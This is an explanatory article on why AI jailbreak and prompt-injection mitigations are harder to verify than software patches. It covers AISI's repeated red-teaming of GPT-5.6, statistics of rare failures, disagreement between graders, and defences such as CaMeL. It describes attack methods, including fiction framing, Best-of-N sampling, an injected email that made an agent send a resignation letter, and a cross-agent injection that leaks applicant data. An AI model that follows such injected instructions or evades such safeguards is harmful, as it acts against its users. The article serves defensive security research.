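The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models and reports its findings to the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the jailbreaks took more expert time to find for some models and kinds of request. The report compares two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on one as on the other.

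The time needed to get past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a large improvement against casual misuse, but a few hours of work will not deter a determined group. The comparison also covers only two models, which is too few to establish a trend.

The effort needed for a jailbreak varies almost as much within a single model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to the companies' investment in protecting a few areas. A mitigation that works for biology may therefore be weak evidence about the same company's safeguards elsewhere.

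### Repairs that testers attacked again

AISI has also tested some safeguards repeatedly while the developer repaired them, which is the nearest equivalent to checking a first fix. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers, who examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before GPT-5.6, developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

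Over several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. By the launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

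So in each round after the first, testers still jailbroke the system after the latest repairs. OpenAI does not say how many rounds there were or whether the later jailbreaks were modified versions of the earlier ones. If they were, the repairs were incomplete, like a software fix that can be bypassed. If they used unrelated weaknesses, the repairs may have worked as intended even though the system was still vulnerable.

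Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could also read the filter's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. Criminals would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks, but they outnumber the testers and can keep trying after launch.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 as well, for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. It does not say whether those testers tried to get around the final mitigations.

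GPT-6 Astra may be harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it also ran new rounds of automated attacks to confirm the improvement. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the refusal rates cover the whole collection, so they don't show whether any individual fix held.

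### Where AI flaws are recorded

Under the CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection, most of these failures will probably never get a CVE record. The error in Anthropic's filter, which let 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer, was a specific implementation flaw. It could qualify for a record if it occurred in a released product. The 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the 2025 design were more serious but probably would not qualify.

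System cards fill part of the gap, but they mainly describe a model at launch. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report, and the company left out details that could help attackers. Individual jailbreaks also have no public ID numbers. So when OpenAI says that Astra still resists the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, outsiders cannot look up what those jailbreaks were, when OpenAI first blocked them, or whether any needed a second fix.

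AI companies also have no standard way to compare how serious jailbreaks are. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system. Such a system would help companies decide what to fix first, but linking a failed mitigation to its follow-up would also require a lasting identifier for each jailbreak.

To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of reported jailbreaks with the date of each report, the date and type of the first change, and the date when someone next got around that change. The list must also include mitigations that held, since failures alone give no denominator. Companies could publish this without the text of the jailbreaks. Researchers could then count how many mitigations failed within 90 days, as Terra Security did for open-source fixes.

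Repairs made before launch, such as most of those in the rounds between AISI and OpenAI, would have to be counted separately.

Bug bounties are a promising source for such a list, because companies already check each report before they pay for it. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid out $95,000 and produced 113 reports. If the company invited the same participants to modify their best attacks after each change to the filters, it could measure how often its fixes stop the modified attacks.

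## Why an AI mitigation is harder to verify than a software patch

A software patch and an AI mitigation can both pass a retest of the reported attack and still be incomplete. But a patch is usually easier to verify, because a reviewer can read the changed lines, specify what the program should now reject, and see from a crash or a leaked file whether an attack worked.

The table compares AI mitigations with software patches on six points. A difference is one of degree if more testing, better grading or more access for outsiders would shrink it, and one of kind if it would remain however much people tested.

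| Question | Software patch | AI mitigation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fault have a location in code? | Usually a few lines | Not if it is in the model | Kind |
| Does the same input give the same result? | Usually | Often not | Degree |
| Can someone state which inputs are bad? | Often, as a rule a program can check | Only by describing what they mean | Kind |
| Can people agree whether an attack worked? | Nearly always | Usually for actions, less often for text | Degree |
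| Can outsiders inspect the change? | Fully for open source, partly for closed | Rarely for a hosted model | Degree |
| Does the next version keep the fix? | Yes, unless someone changes the code | Only if the company trains and tests for it again | Degree |

### No faulty line and no rule for bad inputs

The Linux flaw with the negative count came from an error in one line, and the follow-up fix added one word to that line. A model has no single line to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Nobody can pick out the ones that make it answer a forbidden request written as a scene in a novel, so after retraining the model, the company has to judge the result by how the model behaves.

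The software around a model is easier to check than the model itself. One error let Anthropic's system keep sending text after a filter had flagged it. That error was in a specific part of the code, so developers could fix it like any other bug.

Developers can also often state which inputs a patched program should reject. In the Java library plexus-utils, for example, no file should end up outside the chosen folder, and a tester can check any new file name against that rule. Anthropic's constitution for its filters also contains rules, but they are about meaning, such as whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. A program needs another model to apply such a rule, and that model can make mistakes. Because these rules are too imprecise for a solver to prove that a filter follows them, testers have to rely on samples.

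### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model chooses each token partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt many times and then answer it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the share of a prompt's answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This share was below 1% but above zero for many prompts, including jailbreaks that seemed to fail. A tester who tries each prompt once will miss most of these failures.

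Testers can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. But an attacker uses the product's normal settings and can resend the same prompt until it works or the company blocks the account.

Some software flaws are unpredictable too. The Linux socket crash CVE-2015-6937 depended on the timing of two parts of the kernel, so an attack could fail several times before it succeeded. Testers can deal with unpredictability in both software and AI by repeating the test.

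### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts at a jailbreak and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

If testers try to bypass a safeguard and never succeed, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper bound on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failed attempts, the bound is 0.3%, so a million similar attempts by users could still produce about 3,000 successes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

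If each attempt to bypass a mitigation has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. A test team that stopped after 1,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of seeing no success and might report that the mitigation works.

Neither calculation covers an attacker who changes method after seeing the defence. Both assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, and the first also assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks. An adaptive attacker drops the methods that fail and improves the ones that come close. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly every attack when first tested. Larger tests of the same kind would only have measured the low success rates more precisely.

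An attack's success rate can also rise suddenly. A universal jailbreak may take an expert 100 hours to find, but anyone can copy it once it is public. Hours of expert effort measure a safeguard better than the share of attempts that succeed, because the expert adapts during those hours. However, this measure applies only to the first person who finds the jailbreak.

Tests do not prove that a software patch or an AI mitigation has no bypass. But a software tester can also read the code, and for a small component, a proof may be possible.

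Some properties of an AI safeguard are easy to measure. For example, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's weapons filters refuse should stay fairly steady from month to month, because ordinary users are not trying to trigger refusals. A narrow filter is also easier to test thoroughly because testers can concentrate on a few topics.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A company that counts only successful jailbreaks can't distinguish between 1,000 failed ones. Elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each prompt is to produce the harmful output, show which attempts came closest to succeeding.

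They found a regular pattern among the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor. The table shows an invented example in which a company has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

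| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The riskiest of 1,000 prompts works only once in 10,000 tries, so an ordinary test would almost certainly find nothing, but the riskiest of a million works about once in 15 tries.

Many small risks can also add up. If users send n prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

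1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' elicitation probabilities. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance, the total is again 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the target model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their tests of the riskiest prompt.

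A tenfold margin of error is wide for a safety decision, but a count of zero successes is even less informative. A company could use the method to compare a model before and after a mitigation, even if no jailbreak succeeded in either test. If the highest elicitation probabilities barely changed, the mitigation probably did little.

Like the simpler calculations, the method assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test, but Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot answers billions of prompts a day.

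### Graders that disagree

All these calculations require judging whether each answer was harmful. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model grade them.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 answers to jailbreak prompts to label as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, so the same model could look almost safe or quite unsafe depending on the grader.

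The three smallest graders caused most of the spread. They tended to label a harmful answer as evasive if it was written as fiction or history, which is how many jailbreaks disguise a request. On a second set of 900 answers, one of these graders, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled none as compliant. It still agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were obvious refusals. Without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate was about two to three times the lowest.

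A test that reports no successes is weaker evidence if its grader misses some. On the first set, Llama-3.1-8B marked as compliant only eight of the 152 answers that the reference grader had marked that way. If it missed successes that often in a test of 1,000 attempts and reported none, the upper bound on the true success rate would be about 5.7%, instead of the 0.3% for a grader that misses nothing.

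Graders can also make the opposite mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four specialised graders against 6,642 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. But the labels covered only answers that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals. The graders would probably do much better on a full set of answers.

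The finding matters most for attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the paper, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that a grader considers most harmful, so its reported successes can include answers the grader wrongly judged harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for these errors.

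False alarms are a particular problem when a mitigation works well. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 0.1% of 10,000 attempts and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. It will flag about 100 harmless answers and at most ten harmful ones. Without further checking, the measured success rate would be about 11 times too high. A person can check 110 answers, so the company can still get a good estimate.

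Human graders disagree as well, partly because what counts as harmful is vague. Two of Bin Safi's human raters agreed on 85% of the answers they both read in the first set and 79% in the second. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Anthropic's bounty programme required a certain amount of detail, so an answer that tried to comply but gave too little detail could meet the first standard and not the second.

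Testers can usually tell whether a software exploit ran a command or read a forbidden file. Prompt injection is closer to software in this respect, because testers can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

### Access to the change and to later versions

An outsider can install a software patch and attack it in private, even without the source code, as Akamai did with Microsoft's Windows patch. A hosted model runs on the AI company's computers, so an outsider can only send it prompts, and the company sees every attempt.

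*A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out commercial models because companies often change or withdraw them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce, and because sending harmful prompts for grading frequently led to account suspensions. Monitoring that stops attackers can therefore also block people trying to check a mitigation.

How much access testers get is more a policy choice than a technical limit. Companies can give selected testers more access, as OpenAI did when it let AISI read its filter's reasoning. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and test it as freely as an installed program.

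A company that hosts its AI model can deliver a fix to all users at once, whereas software developers have to wait for users to install a patch, and some never do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company gave a retrained model to every user of the AI agent in its Atlas browser. But hosting also lets a company weaken a safeguard for everyone at once, perhaps by accident, so an outsider's test from last month may no longer apply.

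A software fix normally stays in the source code until someone changes it, which is how the WebKit flaw returned in 2016. But a new AI model may not learn the same refusals as the old one. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models, but this tests only those exact prompts.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OpenAI warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, makes the agency's argument by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

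In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as a search box. A badly written application pastes the text into its own command, and the database runs both. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately. The database then never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but nothing guarantees that the model will ignore them. Blocking suspicious phrases doesn't solve the problem, David C says, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

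OpenAI is pessimistic for a different reason. It compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A browser agent can encounter hostile text in any email, document or web page, and OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting.

OpenAI trained a model to find such attacks. It proposes a hidden instruction, sees in a simulation how the agent would reason and act, and revises the instruction before making its final attempt. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, because OpenAI does not show them the agent's reasoning. One successful attack placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

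OpenAI then retrained the agent on attacks that had worked. This is a better test than a fixed list of old attacks, but the company gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much it helped.

Newer models do much better against known attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 949 prompt injection cases in October 2026. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5, even without a special defence. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the attacks were not adapted to it, and they cite a large study in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

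The NCSC's claim is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, and David C words it cautiously in places. His argument is strong for today's models, but a future model might process instructions and data separately. The argument is about the model itself, and he recommends limiting what the rest of the system can do if the model is fooled. For instance, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

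### Guarantees from code outside the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts this approach into practice. It builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed using two language models so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague:

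1. The first model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks whether a policy allows it.

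For the last step, the interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger, the second model may follow it and write a misleading summary. But even if every attack on it succeeds, it cannot send another email, because the program sends only one.

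CaMeL moves the most important part of the defence into code, where developers can state a rule, find the lines that enforce it, and test or prove them like any other software. The rule restricts actions but doesn't check the meaning of the data, so an attacker can still corrupt a summary or influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The interpreter and policies can also have bugs, but developers can test fixes for these as they would for other software bugs.

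### The cost in completed tasks

With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but later tests found a larger drop.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. But when no attack was present, the agents completed 24.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without it. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Both papers propose rival defences, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result, although both used its released code.

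Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from writing the program in advance. An ordinary agent can choose its next step after reading a search result, while CaMeL's first model has to plan without access to that result. Small models often fail to write a program that runs, and one model failed in 68% of cases in Xu and colleagues' test. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

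On a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, and adding them could block more tasks.

In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model lists the actions it will take before it reads any untrusted text, and does not need to write a program. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the details that matter, such as the recipient or the amount. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks. It also does not restrict the text of messages or the agent's final answer, so an attacker can still insert a false statement there.

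### Gaps between agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. One agent reads the database, a second sends messages and a third coordinates the other two, and all three run CaMeL.

An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent correctly treats the database contents as untrusted, but pastes the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as trusted, so it reads the hidden instruction as a command and also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

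In the 949-case test, such attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though every agent had CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel, much as a parameterised query does. After that change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

GPT-5.5 also scored zero out of 949 without CaMeL. The researchers calculate that both results are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4%, so the test cannot show which system is safer. The reason to trust the system with CaMeL more is its code, which keeps untrusted text, including attacks nobody has tried yet, out of the agents' instructions.
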